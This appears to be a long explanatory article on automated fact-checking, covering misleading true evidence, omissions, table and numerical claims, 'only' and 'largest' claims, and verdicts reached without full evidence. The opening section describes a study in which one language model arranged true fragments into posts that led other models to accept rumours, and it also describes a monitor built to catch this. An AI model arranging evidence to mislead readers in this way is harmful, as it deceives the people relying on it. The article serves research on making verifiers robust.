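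A larger experiment put the misleading arrangement in the evidence instead of the claim. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini selected true fragments about six news events and arranged them as social media posts that hinted at a rumour. Other models read the posts and said whether they supported the rumour. One rumour was that the police officer Ahmed Merabet was the first victim of the 2015 attack on the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo*. The posts placed Merabet near the start of the attack and later reported his death. A model concluded that he had died first, although the posts didn't give the order of the deaths.

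Twelve of the fourteen models accepted more than 65% of the 1,090 rumours. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, acceptance was 77% with the full procedure and 27% when a single prompt produced the posts, so how the facts were selected and presented seems to matter a great deal. A majority vote among five readers didn't solve the problem, since they had all read the same posts.

The acceptance rates probably overstate how often models invented a connection. In the paper's example about a shooting in Ottawa, the rumour was that the suspect had converted to Islam, and the posts said that reports had mentioned a conversion, which is close to stating the rumour outright.

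*Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the same attack, reports that models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible. The reasoning models named in the later study have at most 14 billion parameters, and the newest models in its panel date from 2025, so the finding may not hold for the best current models. Reasoning can plausibly both help a model sort events whose dates it knows and lead it to accept a connection that nobody has established.

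As a defence, Hu and colleagues built a monitor that warns the model when posts promote a conclusion but no single post establishes it. The warning, together with an option to answer "uncertain", raised accuracy by 6 to 29 points. Some of that gain may simply reflect caution. Of the 238 conclusions in the test, 158 were rumours, so a model that never accepted anything would have scored 66%. When names and details were changed to make the events less recognisable, the four models scored 68% to 77%. The monitor is also poorly suited to multi-hop claims, because no single document is supposed to establish them.

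### A false relation or a missing fact?

True statements can also mislead by omission. "The mayor sold her shares four months before the factory closed" may be accurate in every detail, including the order of events. But readers may suspect her of inside knowledge if they aren't told that a new ethics rule required her to sell all her shares that week. The claim contains no false relation to correct, so the remedy is to add a sentence about the rule. The claim that she sold "after learning" of the closure, by contrast, has to be changed.

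"Refuted" is the right verdict when a claim states a false relation between true parts, but not when it misleads by leaving something out. Omissions need either a label such as AVeriTeC's "cherry-picking" or a graded scale. On PolitiFact's scale, as quoted in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), a statement is "mostly false" if it contains some truth but ignores critical facts.

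Omissions are also harder to search for, because nothing in the claim points to the missing fact. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) looks for missing facts by comparing an article with other reports. *RCMN* (2026) found that models could often predict what readers would conclude from a misleading message, but were less reliable at identifying how it misled them, particularly when it did so by leaving information out.

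The objection to calling a claim false because the relation between its parts is false is that the claim may not state that relation. "The mayor learned that the factory would close and sold her shares" suggests that she sold them after she learned of the closure, but it doesn't contain the word "after". The encyclopedia entry *Conversational Implicature* discusses a similar sentence, "Amanda and Beau fell in love and got married". According to the philosopher H. P. Grice, this sentence suggests that they fell in love first, but it is true even if they married first. A speaker can also cancel the suggestion by adding "though not in that order". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* explains that a false suggestion of this kind makes a statement misleading, not false.

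On that view, many of MontageLie's reordered summaries may contain no false statement. That seems too lenient for a summary, which readers expect to follow the order of events unless it signals otherwise. When two people checked 200 of the reordered summaries, they judged that at least 96% at every level had changed in meaning, though one checker was an author of the paper. Readers will agree less about a single sentence whose clauses are joined by "and", and *FEVEROUS*'s test of whether a reader would feel misled depends on the reader.

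A verifier can safely label a claim "Refuted" when its parts are true but a word such as "after" or "because" states a false relation between them. When the relation is only implied, the verifier should write it out and judge it separately: "This suggests that she knew about the closure when she sold, but she learned of it three months later." Readers who didn't infer that relation can then ignore the correction.

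## Why are numerical, comparative and table claims hard for text-trained verifiers?

To check the order of two events, a verifier has to compare two dates as well as match sentences. Claims about quantities often take more work. To check that attendance rose, a verifier may have to add up two columns of figures and compare the totals. If neither total appears in the evidence, a verifier trained to find a sentence that agrees or conflicts with the claim has nothing to match.

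### One table claim, step by step

Suppose a page about an invented town, Harwick, has this table of museum visits, in thousands:

| Museum | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Castle | 120 | 90 |
| Maritime Museum | 45 | 60 |
| Art Gallery | 80 | 95 |
| Railway Museum | 30 | 25 |

The claim is "Visits to Harwick's museums rose in 2019, when the Art Gallery gained 15,000 visits." To check it, a verifier has to do the following:

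1. Find the table. A table of ticket sales or school visits would look similar and give different answers.
2. Pick the cells. The part about all the museums needs all eight figures. The part about the Art Gallery needs two figures and the caption, which gives the unit.
3. Compute. The museums had 275,000 visits in 2018 and 270,000 in 2019. The Art Gallery gained 95 − 80 = 15 thousand.
4. Compare. The Art Gallery's gain is correct, but total visits fell, so the claim is Refuted.

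None of the three results (275, 270 and 15) is in the table. A verifier that relies on resemblance could easily accept the claim, since the table covers the right subject and two of the four museums did gain visits.

Missing evidence is also harder to notice in a table than in text. If a verifier misses a sentence about someone's birthplace, it has no birthplace to check and may answer Not Enough Info. If it misses the Castle's row, it can still add up the other rows. The totals, 155 and 180, show a rise, so it wrongly returns Supported. If it misses the Railway Museum's row instead, both totals come to 245, and it correctly rejects the claim, but because of a wrong sum.

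### Dates, times and areas in the 2019 contest

FEVER gave verifiers little training in this kind of reasoning. Hidey and colleagues found that only 17.81% of the claims in its development set contained dates. For the FEVER 2.0 contest, their program rewrote each claim containing a phrase such as "in 2001" in seven ways. Some versions required arithmetic ("4 years before 2005"), some gave a range ("before 2008"), and some put the date into words ("in the first decade of the 21st century").

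The team wrote its multi-hop time comparisons by hand, using dates from two linked pages. One claim was that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see" it become a state. The verifier has to identify the governor, William Henry Harrison, and find that he died in 1841 and that Indiana became a state in 1816. It also has to recognize that the wording calls for comparing those dates.

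Another team, NbAuzDrLqg, used templates to write claims about the sizes of geographic regions. These required transitive reasoning: if one region is smaller than a second, and the second is smaller than a third, the first must be smaller than the third. Thorne and colleagues report these averages for the contest's eight verifiers:

| Attack | Claims | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
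| Rewritten dates | 94 | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| Multi-hop time comparisons | 24 | 24.5% | 8.3% |
| Size comparisons | 38 | 16.1% | 0% |

No verifier gave a correct verdict with correct evidence on any of the size comparisons. The score doesn't show whether the search or the comparison failed, and probably both did. The time comparisons look even worse given the mix of verdicts. Of the 55 that Columbia submitted, 46 were Supported, so a program that always answered Supported would have given the right verdict on 84% of them. On the Supported and Refuted time comparisons, the verifiers averaged a FEVER score of 2%.

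### What the date rules could and couldn't do

Columbia's repaired verifier handed the date arithmetic to a small program:

1. It split the claim and the retrieved sentences into subjects, verbs and objects, and kept the pieces that contained dates.
2. If several sentences had dates, it used the one that the verifier had ranked highest.
3. It then checked whether the date in the evidence fell within a range, added or subtracted years before comparing, or compared the two dates directly.

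One claim was that the Latvian Soviet Socialist Republic was part of the Soviet Union "3 years after 2009". The program calculated the year as 2012, compared it with 1991, when the Soviet Union dissolved, and refuted the claim.

Accuracy on rewritten dates rose from 31% to 54%. Both before and after the repair, the verifier found complete evidence for 80% of the claims that needed it, so the gain came from better judgement. The rules probably account for nearly all of this gain of about 32 claims, since removing them lowered accuracy on the contest's whole development set by 3 points, or about 35 claims. Still, 54% is only slightly better than the roughly 50% that a program would have scored by always answering Refuted, because half of the rewritten-date claims that Columbia submitted were Refuted.

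Rules like these also work better for events than for conditions that last for years. "3 years before 1983" gives 1980, when Latvia was a Soviet republic, but a rule that looked for an exact match with 1991 would reject the claim even though it is true.

On multi-hop time comparisons, accuracy stayed at 3%, or one claim out of 30, and the verifier got that one right without complete evidence. Search was the main obstacle, since the repaired verifier found everything it needed for only about four of these claims. But it also got a verdict wrong after finding the right pages. For the claim that the most valuable player of the 1976 Canada Cup "was born before the tournament was first held", it found the pages on the tournament and on the player, Bobby Orr. Its rules compared a date in the claim with a date in one sentence of evidence, but this claim needed Orr's birth year from one page and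 the tournament's first year from another.

### FEVEROUS: sentences and table cells together

The claims in *FEVEROUS*, the 2021 successor to FEVER, draw on entire Wikipedia articles, including 11.8 million tables, infoboxes and lists. About 40% of its sets of evidence contain only sentences, 32% only table cells, and 28% both. To build the dataset's 87,026 claims, the team showed annotators either four consecutive sentences or a table of 5 to 50 rows, and asked for three claims:

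- One used only the highlighted material. With a table, annotators were to combine cells where possible, by comparing, filtering, doing arithmetic or finding a maximum or minimum.
- One also used information from outside the highlight, half the time from the same page and half the time from several pages.
- One altered an earlier claim, for example by negating it or swapping one entity for another.

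Different annotators then looked for evidence and chose a verdict, marking a claim as refuted if it would mislead a reader. They recorded evidence even for claims they labelled Not Enough Info, which FEVER does not require.

The team's baseline kept five pages, then picked five sentences and three tables from them. A neural network selected cells from the tables, and another gave the verdict. On the test set, the results were:

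| Evidence used | Full evidence found | Full evidence and right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences only | 19% | 12% |
| Tables only | 7% | 5% |
| Both | 29% | 18% |

Most of the loss in performance occurred during the search for evidence. Given the gold evidence on the development set, the verdict network had F1 scores of 0.89 on Supported claims and 0.87 on Refuted claims, but only 0.34 on Not Enough Info. When the full system had to find the evidence itself, it gave the right verdict for only 62% of the test claims for which it had found all the evidence, probably because it had also retrieved irrelevant sentences and table cells.

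High scores with gold evidence don't show that the network could calculate, because annotators named numerical reasoning as the main challenge for only about 10% of claims. Gold evidence also supplies the relevant cells, and choosing what to count is often harder than counting it. Given the right table, the baseline found 69% of the cells it needed. If it found each cell independently at that rate, it would find all eight of Harwick's figures only 5% of the time. Real errors cluster, so the true rate would be higher, but checking a total or a highest value over a long column would still be risky, since both depend on every cell.

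### What flattening a table loses

The *FEVEROUS* baseline used networks built for text, so it first had to turn each table into a string. Harwick's table would become something like "Museum, 2018, 2019, Castle, 120, 90, Maritime Museum, 45, 60" and so on.

In the grid, a reader can see that 90 belongs to 2019 and that the other 2019 figures are directly below it. The network has to work this out from the string by counting positions. The next 2019 figure comes three items later, or ten items later in a table with ten columns. Tables with two levels of headings are harder still. The string also doesn't clearly mark where a column ends, so nothing shows whether the cells the network selected leave out a row.

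The baseline restored some of the structure by attaching the nearest row and column headings to each cell. These headings identify 90 as the Castle's figure for 2019, but they don't indicate that there are three more figures to add. Long tables were also a problem, so during training the team sampled rows to fit each table into the network's input.

Flattening tables was still a reasonable choice in 2021, because it let the network compare cells directly with sentences, and earlier work had found that a text model with well-flattened tables did better than models designed around table structure. But flattening left the calculation to a network trained to compare texts.

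### From supplied tables to real numerical claims

TabFact, a dataset from 2020, supplies the right table, so a good score shows that a verifier can pick cells, compute and compare, but not that it can find the table. It has 117,854 claims about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, and each claim is either Supported or Refuted. Researchers still use it, for example in *CRAFT* (2026), which tests a system of several cooperating models. A smaller successor, SEM-TAB-FACTS, has 5,715 claims about tables from scientific articles. It adds a third verdict, "unknown", and marks the relevant cells.

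QuanTemp is closer to what fact-checkers deal with. Sinha and Shrestha (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe it as a set of more than 15,000 claims from 45 fact-checking organisations, with over 423,000 evidence snippets. Its verdicts are True, False and Conflicting. *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025* (2025) explains that Conflicting covers evidence that is ambiguous, contradictory or only partly supportive.

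QuanTemp tests more than arithmetic. *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 3 on Fact-Checking Numerical Claims* (V, Setty and colleagues, 2025) classifies 47% of the dataset's claims as statistical, 27% as temporal, 15% as involving an interval and 11% as comparisons. One of the paper's temporal examples is the claim that the 1974 comedy *Young Frankenstein* inspired the title of an Aerosmith song. The claim contains a date, but checking it mainly means finding out where the band got the title.

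CheckThat! is an annual series of fact-checking contests, and its 2025 edition included a task based on QuanTemp. Ten teams entered in English. The best reached a macro-F1 of 59.5, which was not significantly better than the organisers' earlier baseline. The lowest score, 25.57, is what a program would get by always answering False.

The winning team scored 96.2 in Arabic, where the only verdicts were True and False, but 50.3 in Spanish, which also had Conflicting. The datasets differ in other ways, but V and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the third verdict, because a verifier has to work out which aspects of a claim are only half true. This difficulty comes as much from claims being compound as from their numbers.

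The organisers changed the task for 2026. Each training claim came with 20 lines of reasoning written by GPT-4o-mini, and teams had to train a model to rank these by usefulness and then give a verdict (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026, *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab*). The ranking was meant to assess the quality of the reasoning, but the organisers counted a line as useful if it led to the correct verdict, so reasoning that left out Harwick's Railway Museum would pass.

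Sinha and Shrestha, who entered the 2026 contest, report a macro-F1 of 58.98 in English, although their scores for the three verdicts average 57.98. The verdicts differ enormously:

| Verdict | F1 |
|---|---|
| False | 88.8 |
| True | 72.4 |
| Conflicting | 12.7 |

Splitting claims into at most two parts lowered the overall score to 55.8. This may be because the team gave each part the whole claim's verdict during training, so any true part of a false claim was labeled false. Their ranking model had 7 billion parameters, and the contest used new test claims, so we can't tell from this result whether numerical fact-checking improved between 2025 and 2026.

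### Does more computation help?

Chungkham and colleagues tested their trained selector, the model that picks the best of several lines of reasoning, on QuanTemp with ten lines to choose from. In the version shown below, the system used the selector only for claims it classified as complex. The scores are macro-F1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 44.8 | 47.3 |
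| Majority vote | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Trained selector | 53.9 | 51.0 |
| Perfect selection | 72.9 | 66.0 |

The selector added 9 points for Llama and 4 for GPT-4o-mini. A majority vote barely helped Llama and made GPT-4o-mini worse, because a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. For one claim, about the Republican Party's 1956 platform, nine of the ten lines reached the wrong verdict, and the selector picked the only correct one.

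The bottom row gives the score if the system always picks the correct verdict when at least one of the ten lines contains it. This is a generous standard, because ten random guesses among three possible verdicts would include the right one 98% of the time. The models fell far short of that, so on many claims all ten lines must have missed the correct verdict. The models saw only three snippets of evidence per claim, and extra reasoning can't supply a missing figure.

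The training counted a line of reasoning as good whenever its verdict was right, a weakness it shared with the 2026 contest. The selector may therefore have learned to recognize plausible verdicts as well as sound calculations.

### Reasoning in text or running code

A model can also write a program, usually in Python, SQL (a language for querying databases) or a special-purpose language, and let a computer run it. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025), a survey of language models that work with tables, calls this a promising alternative to answering directly in text, which is highly sensitive to the table's format. Columbia's date rules were an early, fixed version of this approach.

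For Harwick, the program would add up each column and check whether the total for 2019 is larger. It would include every row without selecting cells one at a time, and it would get the sums right. A reader could also inspect the program. None of the system descriptions in the overview of the 2025 CheckThat! task mentions running code. That task supplied snippets of text, so the verifiers had no table for a program to query.

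A query can run without an error and still return the wrong result. Before writing one, a model has to match the words of the claim to the names of tables and columns, and "visits" might correspond to a column called "admissions". If the table also had a row of totals, a query that summed the whole column would count every visit twice.

*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) suggests that methods built for small tables may work poorly on large collections. The study tested TabSQLify, a system that uses SQL to cut a table down before a language model reads it. Its accuracy was 3.9% with tables chosen by a search and only 6.4% with the right ones, so choosing the right table was not its only problem. The study's own baseline reached 15.5% with tables it had to find. TabSQLify uses both text and code, so these results don't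 cleanly compare the two. Both systems ran on a model with 30 billion parameters, and stronger models may do much better.

### Units and definitions

Accurate arithmetic doesn't help if the verifier compares the wrong quantities. In the example from Chungkham and colleagues, the claim is that Kenyans abroad sent home over 400 billion shillings, and one snippet gives 3,718 million dollars. The two figures agree if a dollar was worth at least 107.6 shillings, but neither snippet contains the exchange rate. A program could easily do the conversion, but the verifier would first have to determine that it needs the 2021 rate and then find it.

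Definitions are harder to check because the same statistic may have several legitimate ones. One QuanTemp claim puts unemployment in Ohio at 7.2%, but "over 10%" if you include people who have stopped looking for work. Both figures could be right, because they count different people. A verifier that found only the standard unemployment rate might refute the second figure, even though the claim specifies a broader definition.

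The Harwick claim also depends on how "museum" is defined. If a castle doesn't count as one, total visits rose from 155,000 to 180,000 and the claim is true. Someone who wanted to report a rise could leave the Castle out without changing any figure in the table.

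## How can a verifier check a claim of "only", "never" or "largest"?

Leaving one museum out of Harwick's table reversed the verdict. Claims with words such as "only", "never" and "largest" are especially prone to this kind of error because they describe a whole group, even when they name just one member. For example, "Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa" compares Lesotho with the 53 other countries on the continent.

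### One counterexample against every case

The Lesotho claim logically means that every other African country has a larger area than Lesotho. Claims with "every", "never" and "only" have much the same logical form.

| Claim | To support it, show that | To refute it, find |
|---|---|---|
| Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa | every other African country is larger | one that isn't |
| Every councillor voted | each councillor voted | one who didn't |
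| The mayor never missed a meeting | she attended all of them | one that she missed |
| Only the mayor voted no | she voted no and nobody else did | a different vote by her, or one other "no" |

A verifier can refute any of these claims with a single counterexample, but must check every case to support one. The reverse is true when the claim is negated. A verifier can support "Lesotho is not the smallest country in Africa" by finding one smaller African country.

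The last row has two conditions because a claim with "only" has two parts. "Marie Curie is the only woman to have won two Nobel Prizes" means that she won two and that no other woman has. A verifier can easily confirm the first part from her Wikipedia page. It can easily overlook the second part, because a search using the claim's words will mostly return pages about Curie.

Finding nothing about an ordinary claim gives a verifier no reason to accept it, but finding no exception to a "never" claim looks like support. A verifier that stops searching early will therefore tend to accept false claims of this kind.

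### Lesotho and the other 53 countries

Hidey and colleagues cite the Lesotho claim as one that automated systems struggle with, yet it should be easy to refute. Lesotho covers about 30,000 square kilometres, and 11 African countries are smaller, including nearby Eswatini. If a verifier looked up the other 53 countries in random order, the average number of look-ups before it found a smaller one would be:

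(other countries + 1) ÷ (counterexamples + 1) = 54 ÷ 12 = 4.5

An attacker would do better to name the runner-up. The claim "São Tomé and Príncipe is the smallest country in Africa" has only one counterexample, Seychelles, so the average number of look-ups needed to refute it rises to 27.

The true version, "Seychelles is the smallest country in Africa", takes much more work to support. Suppose a verifier looks up the areas of all 54 countries and gets each one right 98% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets them all right only 34% of the time (0.98⁵⁴). It may still reach the right verdict, because a wrong area for Algeria doesn't change the verdict unless it makes Algeria appear smaller than Seychelles, but the verifier can't be sure that its errors were harmless.

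One complete table of areas avoids most of this, because the verifier retrieves every figure at once. *Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026) provides some evidence that this helps. The study gave 20 web agents 228 tasks in Korean, each asking for a complete table, such as the winner in every province in two local elections. On a measure of fully correct rows, GPT-5.5 scored 75% when one page held the whole table and 51% when it had to combine several pages. The single-page tables were all in the easiest of three groups, but most of the gap remains within that group, where the published averages imply a score of about 54% for the other tables.

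The *FEVEROUS* guidelines required annotators to mark every cell in a table's relevant row or column as evidence for a claim such as "highest number of gold medals out of all countries". This evidence covers the whole table but doesn't show that the table lists every country. For example, a medal table that stops at tenth place can show which country won the most gold medals but not which won the fewest.

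### When does silence count as evidence?

Databases have the same problem, because most store true statements and leave out false ones. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to treat a missing entry. The closed-world assumption treats it as false, while the open-world assumption treats it as unknown. The paper's example is a database that lists only Polish citizenship for Marie Curie, who was also a citizen of Russia and France.

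| Was she a citizen of | Closed world | Open world | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Australia? | No | Unknown | No |
| France? | No | Unknown | Yes |

The closed-world assumption suits records that someone keeps complete, such as a company's list of employees or the membership of a major sports league. Elsewhere it produces false denials. The open-world assumption avoids these, but it never allows the answer "no", so it cannot support an "only" claim.

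A compromise is to assume that if a database lists at least one value for something, it lists them all. This works well for birthplaces, since everyone has just one. In the example, a verifier using this assumption would wrongly reject the claim that Curie was French. It would also reject the claim that she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, because the database lists only her physics prize.

It is safer to have an explicit statement that a particular list is complete. The film site IMDb has such statements for some cast lists. A statement of the total number can also help, because it shows how much is missing:

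recall = entries listed ÷ entries that exist

If Curie received 37 awards and the database lists two, its recall is about 5%. If it listed 37, the list would be complete only if every entry was correct, because a list with one wrong award and one missing award also has 37 entries.

When a list is known to be complete, a name's absence from it is evidence. For example, a complete list of Nobel laureates without Stephen Hawking's name is enough to support "Stephen Hawking never won a Nobel Prize", even without a direct statement of the claim.

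Without a statement that a list is complete, a verifier can try to estimate how many members it has missed. Razniewski and colleagues describe a method that biologists use to count fish. The biologists mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. A verifier can do the same with two searches. Suppose each search finds 40 members of a group, and 32 appear in both. The second search finds 80% of the first search's members, so if it finds the rest of the group at the same rate, the group has about 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50 members. Together the searches find 48, so about two are missing.

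The estimate depends on the searches being independent. Web searches favour well-known people and places, so both searches may miss the same obscure ones, making the estimate too low. Related methods for Wikidata, a collaborative database, converged on the right total for five of the eight groups tested. Such estimates can help a verifier decide whether to keep searching, but they can't prove that a list is complete.

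As with Harwick's castle, the answer can also depend on what counts. The number of islands in a country depends on whether islets and rocks are included, and Seychelles is the smallest country in Africa only because Mayotte, which is smaller, is part of France rather than a country.

### Can search agents find a complete set?

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 900 questions, many of which ask for every item that meets several conditions. To decide when to stop searching, an agent has to judge whether no more items exist or it just hasn't found them yet. The best agent, Gemini Deep Research, gave a completely correct answer to 66% of the questions. On another 10% it found all the right items but added wrong ones, on 14% it found only some of the right items, and on 10% it found none.

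A missing item could lead a verifier to accept a false "only" claim, because that item might be the counterexample. A wrongly added item would lead it to reject a true one, because the item would look like a counterexample.

Newer models have done better on the same questions. In OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026), Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 77% of the questions it attempted in August 2026 runs, although it could read only excerpts from search results. In one run, an unnamed model was asked which universities appeared in three rankings. It returned Harvard and Yale but missed Columbia, Princeton and Stanford, because it had never searched for one of the rankings. A verifier with the same evidence could easily have accepted the false claim that only Harvard and Yale appeared in all three.

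Results are much lower when the task is to fill in a large table. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets tasks such as listing all 533 of Taylor Swift's concerts over 15 years with their dates, cities and venues. The best system produced a perfect table 5% of the time. People working alone managed 20% on a sample of 20 tasks, so a perfect table is hard for people too. The agents' main weakness was leaving things out, the error most likely to hide a counterexample. On Jeong's smaller tables, GPT-5.5 had the highest share of perfect answers, at 19%.

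A verifier doesn't need a perfect table to check a "largest" or "smallest" claim, since many errors don't affect which item comes first. For an "only" claim, it may be enough to find the members of the group, which agents do much better than getting every detail in a row right. GPT-5.5 scored 93% on Jeong's measure of membership, compared with 54% for fully correct rows.

But a set can get a high membership score and be missing a counterexample. In part of the analysis, Jeong treats a set as essentially correct if it scores at least 90%. On the election task, which has 34 rows, an agent could leave out six and still pass. Jeong also found that larger sets were no harder when measured by the average share of correct rows, which was 31% to 35% at every size. The chance of getting every row right can still fall as a table grows.

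The two newest studies seem to disagree about whether more searching helps. With one search provider, Claude Opus 5 gave complete answers to 35% of questions when OpenRouter allowed it one turn, 58% with five turns and 77% with 25. Jeong found that the two agents that searched most were among the lowest scorers, and concluded that they were limited by their ability to assemble and check a table. The OpenRouter result is better evidence because OpenRouter varied the search limit for the same model. Jeong compared different models, and weak ones may search more because they are failing to find the answer.

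Other work suggests that agents search too narrowly. Java (2026) reports in conference slides that research agents made only about half of the queries needed to answer a set of complex questions. Multi-hop searches make completeness even harder. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) required agents to follow chains of facts and collect large sets, and their average success rate was 2.39%. Those agents are more than a year old, so newer ones may do considerably better.

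### The first left-handed mayor

An attacker can also make an impressive claim true by narrowing the group it covers. "She is the first mayor to win a third term" may be false while "She is the first left-handed mayor to win a third term" is true. The correct verdict on the narrower claim is then Supported, but readers may think the achievement is much bigger than it is.

An "only" claim is easy to construct because a few details are enough to make almost anyone unique. Suppose a country has had 200 mayors, and we describe each by yes-or-no traits that are independent and equally likely to be yes or no. With five traits, almost every mayor shares a description with another mayor. With ten, there are 1,024 possible descriptions, and a given mayor has a (1023/1024)¹⁹⁹, or about 82%, chance of being unique, so most of them could be described as "the only mayor who...".

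Wu, Agarwal and colleagues (2012), in *On "One of the Few" Objects*, studied a version of the "only" claim that is common in sports journalism. In their example, Karl Malone is one of only two players in the history of the NBA (the American basketball league) with at least 25,000 points, 12,000 rebounds and 5,000 assists. The other is Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, who beat Malone on all three measures. In general, a player can be called "one of the *k*" if fewer than *k* others beat him on every measure listed.

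The writer can set the thresholds to suit the player. On points alone, only the top scorer can be the only player with at least his own total. If the writer adds rebounds, any player whom nobody beats on both can be the only one with at least his totals. Each extra measure lets more players qualify, so a small *k* is weak evidence that the claim is interesting. Wu and colleagues instead limit the number of players who could get the same kind of statement from the same measures. If 100 players could each be "one of the two" for some choice of thresholds, the statement isn't much of a distinction.

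Computers can produce these claims in bulk. *Incremental Discovery of Prominent Situational Facts* (2013) describes a search for facts such as "no one before had a better or equal performance", within a chosen context and set of measures. One of its experiments defines the context with five attributes, each of which can be fixed or left open, so there are 32 ways to narrow the comparison before choosing what to measure. The method keeps only the rarest facts, but a propagandist could use the same kind of search and keep the most flattering one.

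Leaving out a qualifier can make a claim false even when nobody intends to mislead. In a footnote, Razniewski and colleagues describe Marie Curie as one of the two people who ever received two Nobel Prizes. John Bardeen, Frederick Sanger and Barry Sharpless also received two, but each man won both of his in the same field. Adding "in two different fields" would have made the sentence true, since Linus Pauling is the only other person who has done that.

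A verifier can show readers how much a claim depends on its qualifiers by removing them one at a time. For the left-handed mayor, it might report that the claim is true but that three right-handed mayors won a third term before her. It may be unable to establish this, however, because few sources record which hand a mayor writes with. Narrowing a claim can therefore make it both less meaningful and harder to check.

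### Trust an authority, keep searching or abstain?

A verifier should first look for a counterexample, because a single one disproves the claim. The search query should be about the group rather than the claim's subject. If the claim is that Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa, searching for "African countries by area" will lead to a smaller country much faster than "Lesotho smallest country". A verifier can also check the most likely exceptions first.

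If it finds no counterexample, the strength of that evidence depends on how good the search was. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is false before the search, and *r* the chance that the search would find a counterexample if there were one. After a failed search:

chance that the claim is false = p(1 − r) ÷ [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

If a claim starts with a 50% chance of being true, and a search has an 80% chance (*r*) of finding a counterexample when the claim is false, then a search that finds nothing still leaves a 17% chance that the claim is false. Raising *r* to 95% cuts this to 5%. An attacker will prefer claims whose only counterexample is obscure, which makes *r* lower than for ordinary claims. Repeating a similar search may not help much, since it is likely to miss the same things.

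The verifier can instead trust a source that has already covered every case, such as a statistical office's table or a league's official records. This is usually the best basis for a verdict of Supported, as long as the source uses the same definitions as the claim and is recent enough. A record that was correct in 2020 may since have been broken. A news article that only repeats the claim is weaker evidence, because its writer may not have checked the other cases.

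If the verifier finds neither a counterexample nor a complete source, the right verdict is Not Enough Info. It can make that verdict more useful by reporting what it checked, for example "none of the 48 mayors with published biographies did this earlier, but we found no biography for the other 152".

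## How often is a correct verdict reached without the full evidence?

In three tests of multi-hop claims, verifiers reached between 39% and 80% of their correct verdicts without the required evidence. For example, a verifier that reads only one of the three pages a claim needs may well be right when it answers Supported, and label accuracy counts that verdict as fully correct. If the verifier reports what it checked, readers can see how much evidence is behind its verdict.

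### Two scores that also require evidence

One claim in *FEVEROUS* is that Martin Berkeley wrote the screenplay of *Red Sundown*, based on a story by Lewis B. Patten, who often published under three other names. Annotators marked three pieces of evidence: a table cell naming the screenwriter, another naming Patten as the story's author, and a sentence on Patten's own page about his pen names.

The FEVEROUS score extends the FEVER score to table cells and to Not Enough Info claims, so every correct verdict needs at least one complete evidence set. The verifier can return other evidence too, up to a total of five sentences and 25 cells. The HoVer score, which Jiang and colleagues introduced with their dataset, requires the right verdict and at least one marked fact from every page needed. If the verdict on *Red Sundown* is right, the two rules work like this:

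| Evidence returned | Passes HoVer rule | Passes FEVEROUS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Screenwriter cell | No | No |
| Screenwriter cell and pen-name sentence | Yes | No |
| Both cells and pen-name sentence | Yes | Yes |
| All three, plus two irrelevant sentences | Yes | Yes |

The evidence in the second row doesn't connect Patten with the film. It is still enough for the HoVer score, so a verifier can pass without evidence for every link in the claim.

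### How large are the gaps?

Jiang and colleagues trained one version of BERT on evidence their search had found and another on gold evidence. They tested both with evidence from the search.

| | Right verdict | HoVer score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on retrieved evidence | 73.7% | 14.5% |
| BERT, trained on gold evidence | 67.6% | 14.9% |
| People | 88% | 81% |

The first system reached about 80% of its correct verdicts without a fact from every page, compared with 8% for people. Training on retrieved evidence raised accuracy by 6 points but left the HoVer score almost unchanged, so the training apparently improved the model's guesses when evidence was missing.

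A third version of BERT, which was given only the claim, got 63.7% of verdicts right. Guessing would score 50%, since half of the claims are Supported. Adding the retrieved evidence raised accuracy by only 10 points over the claim-only version.

The FEVER 2.0 contest shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Thorne and colleagues report averages of 51.6% for label accuracy and 31.5% for the FEVER score on multi-hop claims, so 39% of the correct verdicts lacked complete evidence. On conjunctions, where the claim names the page to look up, the share was only about 10%.

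The most extreme result was for TMLab's paraphrases, which restated Wikipedia sentences in words borrowed from other texts. Label accuracy was 43% and the FEVER score was 0%. Across nine claims and eight verifiers, 31 of 72 verdicts were correct, but none came with complete evidence. Random guessing among three verdicts would get about 24 right, so this is very weak evidence that the verifiers understood the claims.

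### Where lucky verdicts come from

A claim's wording can give away its label. For example, if annotators often make claims false by adding "not", a model can learn to label claims containing that word as false without checking any evidence. Jiang and colleagues tried to limit this by choosing negated two-hop claims so that 60% had no explicit negation word, but a model that saw only the claim still beat guessing by 14 points. *FEVEROUS* limited the problem more successfully. Its claim-only model was right 58% of the time, compared with 56% for always answering Supported.

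A verifier may also reach the correct verdict from one document. In the three-hop claim about Patrick Carpentier, a verifier that finds only the Ford Fusion page can confirm that the car was introduced in 2006. If it answers Supported on that basis, the verdict is correct, but it would give the same verdict if the claim named the wrong driver.

Tests of question answering have this weakness too. Jiang and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which single-hop models did well on questions meant to require several documents. A newer example comes from *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of four-step questions. One asks which political party in the country of *Candida*'s author was founded a certain number of years before 1968. A model is meant to start by identifying George Bernard Shaw and then Ireland. But the four answer options are Fine Gael, the Labour Party, Fianna Fáil and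 Sinn Féin, so it can work out the country without knowing who wrote the play.
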